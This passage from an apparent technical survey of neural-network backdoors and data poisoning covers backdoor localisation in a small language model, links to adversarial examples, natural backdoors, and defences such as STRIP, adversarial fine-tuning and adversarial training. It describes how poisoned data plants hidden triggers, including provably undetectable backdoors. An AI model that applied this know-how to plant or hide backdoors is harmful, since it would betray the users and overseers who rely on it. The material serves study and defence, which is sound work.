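|---|---|
| None | 0.29 |
| Layer 1 MLP | 0.00, but the text is incoherent |
| Layer 2 MLP | 0.16 |
| Layer 3 MLP | 0.13 |
| Layer 2 and 3 MLPs together | 0.12 |
| Layer 5 MLP | 0.30 |
| Layer 6 MLP | 0.13 |

Attention modules after the first layer mattered less, and modules after layer 8 had little effect. The early MLPs contribute to the backdoor, but removing two of them left about 40% of the original toxicity score, so part of the backdoor must run through other modules. Replacing these two MLPs with simple two-direction functions let Lamparth and Reuel adjust the score between 0.07 and 0.19, but slightly increased validation loss. The backdoor was weak, and they caution that their results may not carry over to stronger attacks or larger models.

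The backdoor's location also depends on which weights training can change. When Lamparth and Reuel froze a single MLP during fine-tuning on the poisoned data, the score fell to between 0.12 and 0.14, whether the MLP was in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22. But replacing the outputs of modules in layers 13 to 22 with their averages had little effect on the finished backdoor. A module can therefore affect how well a model learns a backdoor even if the finished backdoor hardly depends on it.

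## How are backdoors related to adversarial examples?

Moving a network's activations along the backdoor direction can produce the target label without the trigger. An adversarial attack searches for small changes to the input that have a large effect on the prediction, so it might find the same direction by itself. Experiments on image classifiers suggest that it often does. But networks trained on clean data are also vulnerable to such small changes, so it is hard to tell whether an attack has found the backdoor or another weakness.

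### Four points of comparison

An ordinary adversarial attack searches for a separate change for each input. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single small change that makes a trained model misclassify most inputs. It resembles a backdoor trigger because the same change works on many inputs, but the attacker finds it without tampering with training, as with other adversarial examples.

| | Adversarial example | Universal adversarial perturbation | Backdoor |
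|---|---|---|---|
| When does the attacker act? | After training | After training | During training, then again at test time |
| Does the attacker change the model? | No | No | Yes |
| Does one pattern serve all inputs? | No | Yes, for most inputs | Usually |
| What must the attacker know? | The model, or a similar one to practise on | The same, plus some sample inputs | The trigger |

Some backdoors use a different pattern for each image, but one fixed procedure generates them all. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, add that a universal perturbation has to be nearly invisible and doesn't make the model predict any particular label. A trigger makes the model predict the target label, and it may be conspicuous as long as a person would still recognise the object in the picture.

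Someone who poisons the training data chooses the trigger in advance and never needs to see the model. However, anyone who later obtains the weights may be able to find a working trigger by searching for one. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that an attacker who controls the training can hide a backdoor much better. In a large class of deep networks, the trainer can plant a backdoor that leaves the weights with almost the same probability distribution as honest training would. The trainer keeps a secret that gives them adversarial examples for every input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can find any in a feasible amount of time. In these unusual adversarial examples, two very different inputs produce almost the same output.

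### Adversarial examples drift to the target label

Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning for Backdoor Defense*, attacked image classifiers with untargeted adversarial examples, which are designed to cause any wrong label, made from 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. In a clean model, the wrong labels were spread about evenly, with roughly 11% in each of the nine other classes. In a backdoored model, more than 40% of the adversarial examples received the backdoor's target label, even though the attack used neither the trigger nor the target label.

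The same drift appeared for all ten possible target labels, for five kinds of backdoor, and on traffic signs and ten ImageNet classes. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, an extended version of the work, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) also found it with a second search method and with two measures of perturbation size.

One variant of the experiment helps to rule out the alternative explanation that the target class is just easy to reach. Its trigger moves every image to the next class in the list, so each class has its own target. The adversarial examples also tended to move to the next class, which a single easy class can't explain.

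Karayalçin and colleagues note that a defender could use the drift of adversarial examples towards one class as a clue to the backdoor's target label. The absence of drift is less informative because, as Abad and colleagues warn, a backdoor may still exist and be reachable when adversarial examples don't favour its target class.

Mu and colleagues go further and conclude that adversarial examples and triggered images activate the same neurons. Their evidence is that, in the features just before the final layer, triggered images are closer to a backdoored model's adversarial examples than to a clean model's. For the warping trigger WaNet, the distance was 15.9 with the backdoored model and 48.1 with the clean one. The difference was smaller for the BadNets patch, with distances of 85.1 and 102.6.

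A distance over the whole layer can't show which neurons are responsible. Images that receive the same label also tend to have similar features at this depth, whatever led the network to that label. In Niu and colleagues' plot of the features, most of the adversarial examples and triggered images lie close to genuine images of the target class. The adversarial examples may therefore use the backdoor or just resemble the target class. Abad and colleagues raise the same problem for attacks that deliberately aim at the target label, which can succeed through shortcuts unrelated to the backdoor. A more direct test would be to remove the backdoor direction from the network and check whether the drift disappears.

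### Why an attack would head for the target label

A linear classifier shows how a backdoor could cause the drift. Such a classifier gives each class $j$ a weight vector $w_j$ and a score $s_j$, and predicts the class with the highest score. For an input of class $y$, the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary with class $j$ has length

$$d_j = \frac{s_y - s_j}{\lVert w_y - w_j\rVert}.$$

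Suppose the score gap to every other class is 2 and each weight difference has length 2, so all the boundaries are at distance 1. Now let the poison add a component of length 1.5 to the target class's weights along the trigger, a direction that clean images don't use. The clean scores stay the same, but the weight difference for the target class grows to $\sqrt{2^2 + 1.5^2} = 2.5$, and its boundary moves to a distance of 0.8. With a perturbation budget of 0.9, an attack can now reach the target class and no other. The shortest perturbation that reaches it has a component along the trigger equal to 60% of its length.

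Mu and colleagues prove a related result. As in Manoj and Blum's analysis, the trigger $P$ is perpendicular to the clean data. The attacker adds it to $\ell$ training examples, and training penalizes large weights. For an adversarial perturbation $r$ with a part $r_P$ along the trigger, they show that

$$\frac{\lVert r_P\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert} \ge \frac{a\,\ell\lVert P\rVert^2}{\sqrt{a^2\ell^2\lVert P\rVert^4 + \left(\ell\lVert P\rVert^2 + \dfrac{\sqrt2\,K}{e^{\tau}+K}\right)^2}}, \qquad a = \sqrt2 - 1,$$

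where $K$ is the number of classes and $\tau$ is the margin by which a clean model separates them. The theorem requires a large margin and a small perturbation budget.

Mu and colleagues interpret this as showing that the perturbation is "very similar" to the trigger, but the bound is too weak to establish this. Even when the fraction with $K$ is negligible, the right-hand side is only about 0.38, which allows an angle of up to 67.5° between the perturbation and the trigger. The actual angle may be much smaller.

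The theorem also assumes part of what it is supposed to explain, because its perturbation is a single pattern chosen to push all inputs towards the target class. The experiments search for a separate perturbation for each image and accept any wrong label. The proof also has the attacker put the trigger on correctly labelled images of the target class, while the experiments mostly use false labels. The distance calculation suggests why an untargeted attack might also choose the target class, but it assumes the boundaries are equally far away initially. If another class were already at a distance of 0.5, the attack would usually go there instead.

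### Repairing a model with its own adversarial examples

If adversarial examples resemble triggered images, training on them with their true labels should break the link between the trigger and the target label, just as training on correctly labeled triggered images would. The defender could do this without knowing the trigger.

Mu and colleagues call this adversarial fine-tuning. The defender generates adversarial examples against the backdoored model from a small set of clean images, then fine-tunes the model on them with the original labels. A second round of fine-tuning on the unaltered images recovers some of the lost accuracy. The results below are for CIFAR-10, where the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training data and the defender had clean images equal to about 5% of the training set.

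| Trigger | Clean accuracy before / after repair | ASR before | ASR after ordinary fine-tuning | ASR after adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 85.6% / 81.8% | 100% | 14.2% | 2.4% |
| Blended picture | 85.1% / 81.7% | 99.0% | 26.5% | 3.9% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 84.0% / 82.3% | 98.8% | 10.2% | 2.7% |
| Pattern that depends on the image | 94.7% / 93.3% | 99.2% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
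| Warping (WaNet) | 94.2% / 94.1% | 99.5% | 12.8% | 1.5% |

The repair works well against all five triggers, but ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the drop in ASR. Fine-tuning alone lowers the ASR to 14.5% on average, and adding adversarial examples lowers it to 2.4%. Niu and colleagues' later comparison includes a pruning method that perturbs the network's weights instead of the input images. On CIFAR-10, that method left an ASR of 0.6% to 1.8%, about the same as the 0.5% to 1.4% they report for adversarial fine-tuning. The repair's success is therefore only weak evidence that adversarial examples use the backdoor.

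A defender who has no clean images can use the poisoned training set instead if the poison fraction is low. At 1%, the average ASR on CIFAR-10 fell to 4.1%. At 10%, the ASR dropped at first and then rose again, presumably because the network kept seeing triggered images with the target label. Stopping early left an average ASR of 20.2% and a clean accuracy of only about 70%. Randomly cropping and flipping the images helped against the BadNets patch, whose position matters, and in one comparison lowered the ASR after repair from 12.1% to 4.9%.

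Niu and colleagues deal with the remaining poison by alternately repairing the model and filtering the data. After each small repair, they set aside images on which the repaired and original models disagree, since these are probably poisoned, and train the model to unlearn them. Starting from a random tenth of the poisoned training set, they reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to between 0.3% and 1.4%, with clean accuracy between 92% and 94%.

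### Natural backdoors

Tao and colleagues downloaded 56 normally trained, unpoisoned models, including 40 image classifiers and 14 language classifiers, and searched them for triggers. They found 315 of what they call natural backdoors, with at least one in every model.

One method optimizes a trigger to make a model give many different inputs the same chosen label, with a penalty that keeps the trigger small. For image classifiers, it usually needed only 100 to 300 sample images. A trigger counted as valid if it was no larger than those in published backdoor attacks of the same type. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to be classified as the target label. In a model that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the classification of about 90% of test reviews.

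By the four-point comparison, these are closer to universal adversarial perturbations than to backdoors, because the attacker acts after training and does not change the model. They differ from ordinary universal perturbations mainly in having a target label and a looser limit on size and form. The looser limit affects the count because it allows triggers such as the type that replaces half of the picture with half of a picture from another class. This type succeeded almost every time on the CIFAR-10 models, but a change that large might also change how a person would label the picture.

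The training data seem to be the main cause. Tao and colleagues built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models and tried them on other models trained on the same data. Most had an attack success rate above 70%, even though these models had different designs. This fits Khaddaj and colleagues' view that triggers are ordinary features.

Adversarial training gave limited protection. Tao and colleagues tested five ImageNet models adversarially trained with different perturbation budgets. At small budgets, they found valid patches with an ASR above 70%. At the largest budget, the patch had to exceed the size limit, but that model's clean accuracy was only 56.1%, compared with 75.8% for a normal model. For triggers that change the style of the whole image, a larger budget didn't always help. The ASR was 20% at a budget of 1 and 60% at a budget of 3.

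Natural backdoors complicate the search for planted ones. If a defender finds a small patch that makes a model classify most images as cats, an attacker may have planted it, or the model may have learned it from ordinary photographs of cats. Tao and colleagues cite earlier work in which scanners flagged clean models as poisoned for this reason. Drift towards one class is similarly ambiguous. Mu and colleagues could compare their backdoored models with clean ones, but a defender with a single suspect model usually has no clean copy. Even after a repair, a pattern that still produces the target label might exploit what is left of the backdoor or a weakness unrelated to the attack.

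Tao and colleagues searched for warping triggers in clean CIFAR-10 models. The triggers they found had an average attack success rate of only 31.5%, and they conclude that this type of backdoor has no natural counterpart. A warping trigger that works almost every time would therefore be better evidence of poisoning than a patch trigger that works as often.

### Trapdoors

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, used backdoors to defend against adversarial attacks. The defender deliberately poisons the model to plant a backdoor, called a trapdoor. An attacker who later searches for adversarial examples tends to find the trapdoor, because it offers an easy way to change the label. The resulting inputs have internal features like those of images with the trapdoor's trigger. The defender knows this trigger, so they can recognise these inputs and reject them.

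Shan and colleagues support this with proofs and with tests against a range of strong attacks. Their result is better evidence of a causal link than drift in a model of unknown history, because the defender chooses which weakness to add and then looks for that weakness in the attacks.

The link doesn't hold for every adversarial example, however. Before finalising their paper, Shan and colleagues worked with an outside researcher to design attacks against trapdoors, and these attacks weakened the defence. A planted backdoor makes one route to the wrong label easier to find, but an attacker who knows to avoid that route can still exploit the model's other weaknesses.

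### How far the likeness goes

Backdoors and adversarial examples both work because a model responds strongly to a pattern that a person would ignore, and similar training can weaken both. Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 model on natural patch triggers, much as Mu and colleagues trained on adversarial examples. Retraining reduced the attack success rate of natural patches from 95.0% to 26.9% and clean accuracy from 93.1% to 91.0%. Triggers that combine two pictures still had a 100% success rate.

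Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) connect the two problems in theory in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. They prove that every classification task allows at least one of three things: a backdoor-based watermark, an adversarial defence, or an attack whose ordinary-looking questions fool every defender with the given computing power. The watermark lets a model's owner ask secret questions that look ordinary but that anyone who copied the model will get wrong. The defence answers an attacker's questions correctly or detects them. A strong enough defence would also handle the watermark's questions, so the two compete. But they construct tasks that allow both, because the outcome depends on how much computing power each side has. This kind of watermark only has to cause errors and needs no common trigger or target label, so the theorem doesn't predict how a poisoned image classifier will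 behave.

Defences designed for planted triggers often fail on natural ones. STRIP overlays an input with many clean images and rejects it if the prediction hardly changes, since a planted trigger tends to keep producing the target label. Tao and colleagues tested it on natural triggers that change a limited number of pixels and work on all classes. It let through at least 20% of the triggered images in 17 of 20 ImageNet models. Fine-Pruning also had little effect. Tao and colleagues explain that natural triggers rely on features the network uses for ordinary images, so they blend in with the overlaid images, and pruning can't separate them from normal behaviour.

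Protection against one kind of attack can also improve without the other. Niu and colleagues added parts of their method one at a time to an earlier version, for a CIFAR-10 model with a blended-picture trigger:

| Version | ASR | Accuracy on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 100% | 0.2% |
| Earlier version of the repair | 1.2% | 50.6% |
| With unlearning of poisoned images | 0.5% | 50.7% |
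| With better filtering of poisoned images | 1.0% | 61.1% |

Unlearning cut the backdoor's remaining attack success rate by more than half but left accuracy on adversarial examples almost unchanged. Better filtering raised that accuracy by about 10 points and barely affected the attack success rate. So once the repair has weakened the backdoor, most of the adversarial examples that still succeed probably exploit other weaknesses.

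## Why does a triggered input keep its wrong label under attack?

Adversarial attacks on clean images in a backdoored network often change the prediction to the target label. An image with the trigger already has that label, so an attack has to change it to a different one. This is harder the farther the trigger has pushed the image past the decision boundary.

### Distance to the decision boundary

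The margin of an input is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its label. Suppose a perturbation may change each coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$. With the weights $(1,-1)$ from the two-coordinate example, the score is $x_1 - x_2$. The most effective perturbation raises one coordinate by $\varepsilon$ and lowers the other by $\varepsilon$, which moves the score by $2\varepsilon$. The input reaches the boundary when this equals the size of its score:

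$$\varepsilon_{\min} = \frac{|x_1 - x_2|}{|1| + |-1|} = \frac{|x_1 - x_2|}{2}.$$

| Input | Score | Label | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, $(1,0)$ | 1 | True | 0.5 |
| Trigger weaker than in training, $(1,1.2)$ | −0.2 | Target | 0.1 |
| Trigger as in training, $(1,2)$ | −1 | Target | 0.5 |
| Trigger stronger than in training, $(1,3)$ | −2 | Target | 1 |

If the trigger is as strong as it was in training, the triggered input's label is exactly as easy to change as the clean input's. A weaker trigger still produces the target label, but a tiny perturbation is enough to change it. The wrong label is harder to change than the right one only if the trigger is stronger than it was in training.

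The tie between $(1,0)$ and $(1,2)$ arises because least squares fits every training point to a score of exactly 1 or −1. Deep classifiers usually train on a different loss, which keeps falling as the training label's score rises further above the others. Poisoned images all share a trigger that is easy to learn, so their target score can rise far above the others, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

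### Random noise around triggered images

Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, tested how stable predictions are around triggered images. They made 250 copies of each test image, added random Gaussian noise to each copy, and recorded the share $p_k$ of copies that the network assigned to class $k$. From these shares they computed the entropy

$$W = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

which is zero when every copy gets the same label and grows as the labels spread out.

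Predictions were more stable for triggered images than for clean ones, even though a triggered dog still looks like a dog and might be expected to lie close to the "dog" region. With little noise, $W$ was close to zero for triggered images and clearly higher for clean ones. Adding a pattern that the network had never seen in training did not stabilize predictions in this way.

More reliable backdoors also had more stable predictions. The correlation between $W$ and the ASR was −0.58 across 79 combinations of network and target class on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes, and −0.77 across 17 cases on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because Grosse and colleagues stopped training at about 60% clean accuracy to avoid overfitting. A network that misclassifies four clean images in ten probably has many others close to a decision boundary. But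 the Fashion-MNIST networks were about 90% accurate and showed the same pattern.

The stability doesn't require poisoned training data. Grosse and colleagues searched trained networks for patterns that give all images the same label, and the patterns they found also stabilised predictions, even in clean networks. So a stable prediction means that some pattern dominates the image, but that pattern could be a natural backdoor like those Tao and colleagues found.

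Random noise is also a much weaker test than an adversarial attack. For a linear score with $d$ weights of equal size $w$, an attack that changes every input value by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction moves the score by $\varepsilon w d$. Noise of typical size $\sigma$ moves it by about $\sigma w\sqrt{d}$, because most of the random changes cancel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise would have to be about 55 times larger per value to move the score as far. A triggered image could therefore keep its wrong label under a lot of noise even if its margin is small.

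### Adversarial attacks on triggered images

In *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained six 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10, poisoning 10% of the images with a different method for each network. They then attacked the clean and poisoned training images with projected gradient descent and counted the steps until the predicted label changed. Each step changes a pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, so the count roughly measures the margin.

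For all six backdoors, poisoned images generally took more steps to change label than clean ones, though some changed after only a few. Yin and colleagues adjusted the step counts for the size of each image's gradient and set aside the images with the highest values. For five of the backdoors, this caught 96.7% to 99.6% of the poisoned images and wrongly caught 1.1% to 1.7% of the clean ones.

The warping trigger and two others took more steps to overcome than the BadNets patch and the blended picture. Yin and colleagues say that stronger attacks are harder to undo. The margin depends on how far a trigger moves the network's scores. "Stronger" can't just mean a higher ASR, because the blended picture and the warp both reached 100%, and it can't mean a more visible trigger, because people can hardly see the warp.

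The network had trained on these images, so it had fitted the target label to each poisoned one. New images with the same trigger may have smaller margins.

Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train a Backdoor-Robust Model on a Poisoned Dataset*, used a different perturbation, an adversarial pattern computed for each training image and applied only within a randomly placed patch. They measured how much it changed the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, once with a BadNets patch as the trigger and once with a blended picture. Predictions for most poisoned images barely changed, but the sizes of the change for clean and poisoned images overlapped.

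A triggered input keeps its wrong label more easily under this test than under the one Yin and colleagues used. A patch in a random place usually misses a 3-by-3-pixel trigger in the corner, and it can cover only part of a trigger picture blended into the input, so much of the trigger stays intact in both cases.

Because of the overlap, Pu and colleagues use the test to find poisoned images indirectly. They select the images whose predictions change most, which are probably clean, and train the network to unlearn them. Repeating this destroys the network's ability to do the ordinary task but leaves the backdoor, so the images it still classifies according to their training labels are probably poisoned. A new network trained on the remaining images had an average ASR of 0.3% across eight attacks, compared with 74.5% without the defence. Clean accuracy fell from 85.8% to 84.3%.

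Pu and colleagues also prove that triggered images keep the target label under perturbation, but their proof replaces the network with kernel regression, which labels an input by its similarity to the training examples. The result holds in the limit where there are as many poisoned examples as clean ones. Their experiments had about one poisoned image for every nineteen clean ones, so the theorem doesn't explain their results.

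### Why the true label often comes back

When an attack does change the target label, the model often assigns the image its true class. Yin and colleagues report that this happened to at least 40% of the poisoned images for every backdoor they tried. If the new labels had been spread evenly over the nine other classes, only about 11% would have been correct. In their abstract, they call a return to the true label "highly likely", but a minimum of 40% doesn't support a claim that strong.

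The earlier traffic-sign example shows why the true class has an advantage. The backdoor direction raised a stop sign's speed-limit score to 11 and left its stop score at 8. Suppose a third class, "warning", has a score of 3. An attack on the current label lowers the speed-limit score, and the label becomes "stop" as soon as that score drops below 8. To get "warning" instead, the attack would have to close a gap of 8 points rather than 3.

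If the trigger had erased the stop-sign features, "stop" would have no such lead over "warning". Under attack, triggered images often return to their true class, which suggests that the trigger outweighs the ordinary features but leaves them largely in place. The attack can still move an image to a different class, because the perturbation adds misleading features of its own and some images resemble several classes even without a trigger.

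Yin and colleagues suggest that a successful perturbation has "escaped the backdoor neurons", so the network responds to the image again. They didn't measure which neurons were active, and the stop-sign calculation works without any neurons reserved for the backdoor. But they showed that the new labels are useful. When they relabelled the suspected images this way and retrained the network, clean accuracy averaged 85.0% and the ASR 0.3%, compared with 83.2% and 1.3% with random labels.

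In the study where shifting a small square disabled the backdoor, Li and colleagues also looked at which pixels most influenced the prediction. On triggered images, these were mainly in the square. Flipping or slightly shrinking the images moved the influential pixels to the object's outline and restored the true labels. The network's most important internal connections then resembled those it uses for clean images. So the object's features were still available once the trigger stopped working, even though nobody had searched for a perturbation to recover them.

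### Blending in a second picture

A trigger that outweighs the features of one image may also outweigh those of two. The detector in *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which Tao and colleagues later tried on natural triggers, uses this idea. It blends each incoming image separately with 100 randomly chosen clean images. A blend of two clean digits usually looks ambiguous, so the network becomes uncertain, but if the incoming image contains a trigger, the network stays confident of the target label.

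If $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the network gives class $i$ for blend $n$, the detector computes

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

over $N = 100$ blends and rejects the input if $H$ is too low. Strictly, this measures how confident the network is about each blend, and not whether the blends agree with one another. The defender sets the threshold using clean images alone, for example so that the detector rejects 1% of them by mistake.

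At that threshold, the detector missed 1.85% of MNIST digits with a small square trigger. It missed none of the 2,000 triggered images in each of four other tests, on digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. In one CIFAR-10 test, the lowest $H$ for any clean image was 0.029, while the highest for any triggered image was below 0.00000001. When the trigger was a faint cartoon picture covering the whole image, these two values were much closer, at 0.0035 and 0.0024.

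The two-coordinate example shows how strong a trigger must be to survive blending. A linear model's score for an equal blend is the average of the two original scores. Blending $(1,2)$ with the clean point $(1,0)$ gives a score of zero, which is on the boundary. Blending $(1,3)$ with the same point gives −0.5, which keeps the target label. The backdoors that Gao and colleagues tested must therefore have pushed images well past the boundary.

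One suggestion for text is to replace random words instead of blending inputs, since most replacements will miss the trigger. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to text and audio.

The method has trouble with backdoors that need the image's ordinary features as well as the trigger, because blending can disturb those features. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to respond to the trigger on seven of the ten classes. The trigger worked on 98.2% of images from those classes, but on 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The values of $H$ for triggered and clean images still had different distributions, but Gao and colleagues concede that a defender who has never seen a triggered image probably couldn't use the difference.

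The second picture can also cancel the trigger. In examples from *MISA* (2021), a clean image has white pixels exactly where the trigger sits, and the model no longer gives the blend the target label. For some traffic-sign models with the trigger in the main part of the picture, triggered images had a higher $H$ than clean ones, so no threshold of this kind would catch them.

### Small distortions that break the trigger

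A trigger can survive heavy blending but fail when moved by three pixels. The shift looks like the smaller change to a person, but it may change the network's input a lot. We can add a third coordinate to the example for a neighbouring position in the image, with a weight of zero because the trigger never appeared there in training. Moving the trigger changes $(1,2,0)$ to $(1,0,2)$, and the score goes from −1 back to 1. Two coordinates change by 2 each, which is four times the margin of 0.5.

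A large margin gives no protection against a shift, because a shift changes pixels by far more than the usual perturbation budget allows. Moving a grey square with a value of 128 across a black background changes the pixels it leaves by 128 levels, while ten steps of the attack that Yin and colleagues used can change a pixel by at most 10.

Li and colleagues' defence shrinks the image and pads it, which also moves the trigger because the smaller image is placed at random within the frame. The table below shows their CIFAR-10 results. The last column is for networks whose poisoned training images were randomly flipped, shrunk and padded.

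| Trigger | ASR, unaltered | ASR, shrunk by 2 pixels | ASR, shrunk by 4 pixels | ASR, shrunk by 4 pixels, varied in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque square | 100% | 22.7% | 1.6% | 100% |
| Faint square | 100% | 40.8% | 1.8% | 98.7% |
| Clean-label pattern | 95.6% | 67.1% | 3.7% | 90.9% |

Cameras can cause similar changes, since a photographed trigger may differ in position and appearance from the digital one used in training. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), Li and colleagues printed triggered CIFAR-10 images and photographed them from different distances. The ordinary BadNets network gave the photographs their true labels, while the network trained on varied triggers classified them all as deer, the target label. The paper shows only a handful of photographs. The Post-it note that Gu and colleagues stuck on a stop sign did work without training on varied triggers,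 possibly because their training photographs already showed signs at many sizes and positions.

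## Does adversarial training keep a backdoor from being learned?

Adversarial training on poisoned data lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to almost zero in one experiment but raised it from 4% to 65% in another. This training teaches a network to keep its prediction when an image changes slightly. It might stop a backdoor from forming because adding a trigger also changes the image.

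These experiments train a new network on poisoned data, whereas the adversarial repair described earlier starts from a network that already has the backdoor. The repair also uses perturbations designed to stand in for the unknown trigger, as *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) explains, while ordinary adversarial training does not.

### Adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor

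In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) trained the same network design twice on the same poisoned data, once normally and once adversarially. The trigger was a small patch in the bottom right corner, 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. They used clean-label poisoning, so all the poisoned images came from the target class. The perturbation budget was 0.3 of the brightness range on MNIST and 8 of 255 brightness levels on the other two.

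| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary / adversarial training | Accuracy on adversarial examples, ordinary / adversarial training | ASR, ordinary / adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% / 98.8% | 0% / 93.4% | 17.2% / 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% / 79.3% | 0% / 48.9% | 64.1% / 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 72.4% / 55.5% | 0.1% / 18.4% | 3.9% / 65.4% |

Adversarial training protected against adversarial examples, as usual, but it made the backdoor much more reliable on all three datasets. Weng and colleagues report poisoning 5% of the training examples, which on CIFAR-10 is half of the target class. That figure can't mean the same thing on ImageNet, where each of the 1,000 classes makes up only about 0.1% of the images.

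The effect also occurs with less poisoned data. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the ASR was 15.2% after ordinary training and 88.9% after adversarial training. The ASR rose from 31.1% to 69.8% for a single-pixel trigger, and from 31.4% to 95.1% for a patch placed in random corners. Weng and colleagues also tried interval bound propagation, a training method that calculates a guaranteed limit on how far any allowed perturbation can move the network's output. With 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this method raised the ASR from 81.8% to 100% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.7% to 50.8%.

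### Why the trigger gains influence

Weng and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing robust from non-robust features. Non-robust features help to predict the label, but a small perturbation can reverse them. Adversarial training teaches the network to ignore these features and rely on robust ones. A patch is a robust feature because a change of 8 brightness levels can't remove a black-and-white pattern. The patch also always appears with the target label in the poisoned data.

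Suppose a network adds up the clues for each class. A picture of a dog contains one strong clue of size 1 and forty faint clues of size 0.05 that add up to 2. The trigger is a clue of size 2 for the target class, "bird". After ordinary training, the network gives a dog picture with the trigger a score of 3 for "dog" and 2 for "bird", so it still labels the picture correctly.

If an adversarial attack can change each clue by up to 0.1 during training, it can turn every faint clue from 0.05 to −0.05, so the network learns to ignore all forty. But the attack can only reduce the trigger from 2 to 1.9, so the trigger remains useful. After this training, the same dog with the trigger scores 1 for "dog" and 2 for "bird", so the backdoor works.

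Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack also worked by making the poisoned images harder to recognise. In adversarial training, the defender makes every image harder to recognise at every training step.

Direct evidence for this explanation is limited. Weng and colleagues show which pixels most affect the predictions for one clean and one poisoned ImageNet picture. The adversarially trained network relies more on shapes that a person would recognise, but two pictures only illustrate the explanation.

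Weng and colleagues also describe an apparent counterexample, a trigger that sets the blue values in a small region to zero. People hardly notice it, and the paper calls it non-robust, yet adversarial training raised its ASR from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 1.1% to 16.4% on ImageNet. But the budget limits how far each pixel value may change, whether or not a person would notice. Setting a blue value of 100 to zero changes it by 100 levels, and an attack limited to 8 levels can't undo that. The trigger is therefore robust to the perturbations used in training, so it fits the explanation better than Weng and colleagues suggest.

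### Effects on other defences

Adversarial training may also make the poisoned images harder to find. Weng and colleagues tested two methods that look for training images that produce unusual activations inside the network. With an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 and 5% poisoning, 50.1% and 48.2% of the images they removed were poisoned. Removing images from the target class at random would have done about as well, because half of that class was poisoned. With an ordinarily trained network and dirty-label poisoning, the figures were 81.6% and 100%.

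A third method, Neural Cleanse, worked better on the adversarially trained networks. It reconstructs a likely trigger from the finished network, then trains the network to ignore it. For a complicated watermark on CIFAR-10, it left an ASR of 39.3% in the ordinary network but 1.2% in the adversarially trained one. Both comparisons changed the label type along with the training method, so they can't separate their effects.

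### When adversarial training blocks the backdoor

Manoj and Blum got nearly the opposite result on MNIST. They used dirty-label poisoning, with a faint X in the top left corner as the trigger. The X changed no pixel by more than 0.3 of the brightness range, the same limit they used for adversarial training. They trained each network for only two passes through the data.

After ordinary training, the backdoor worked on 100% of triggered digits at every poison fraction tested, but after adversarial training it almost never worked. The table shows the results for target label 0. Across all ten target labels, the highest attack success rate after adversarial training was 6%.

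| Poison fraction | ASR after adversarial training | Robust training error | Expected error if the network ignores the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 9% | 9% |
| 5% | 0% | 13% | 14% |
| 15% | 1% | 24% | 23% |
| 20% | 0% | 27% | 27% |
| 30% | 5% | 41% | 36% |

Robust error is the share of examples that the network gets wrong when an attack may change them within the budget. Manoj and Blum suggest using it as a warning, because it rises with the amount of poison. The last column, which isn't in their results, gives the robust error on the training set if the network kept its 9% error on clean digits and gave every poisoned digit its true label. Each poisoned digit would then count as an error, because its training label is false. These figures are close to the measured ones up to 20% poisoning, so the rise in robust error seems to come mostly from poisoned images that the network doesn't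 fit. At 30%, the poison also harms the ordinary task, and robust error on clean test digits rises from 9% to 19%.

The warning is less useful on harder data. When a network's robust error on clean images is already about 50%, as on CIFAR-10, poisoning 0.5% of the training set would raise that error by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The defender would also need to know what error to expect from clean data. Clean-label poisoning might not raise the error at all, because a network that ignores the trigger can still fit the poisoned images.

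### The theorem behind the experiment

Manoj and Blum's theorem describes a defender who knows a set $\mathcal{F}$ of possible changes to an input. The set contains the attacker's trigger, and none of its changes alters the true label of a clean input. For a classifier $h$ and $n$ training examples, the robust error is

$$R(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{T\in\mathcal{F}}\;\mathbf{1}\left[h(T(x_i)) \neq y_i\right],$$

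where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it doesn't. An example therefore counts as an error if any change in $\mathcal{F}$ makes the classifier get it wrong. The defender finds the classifier with the lowest $R$, accepts it if $R$ is very small, and otherwise rejects the training data.

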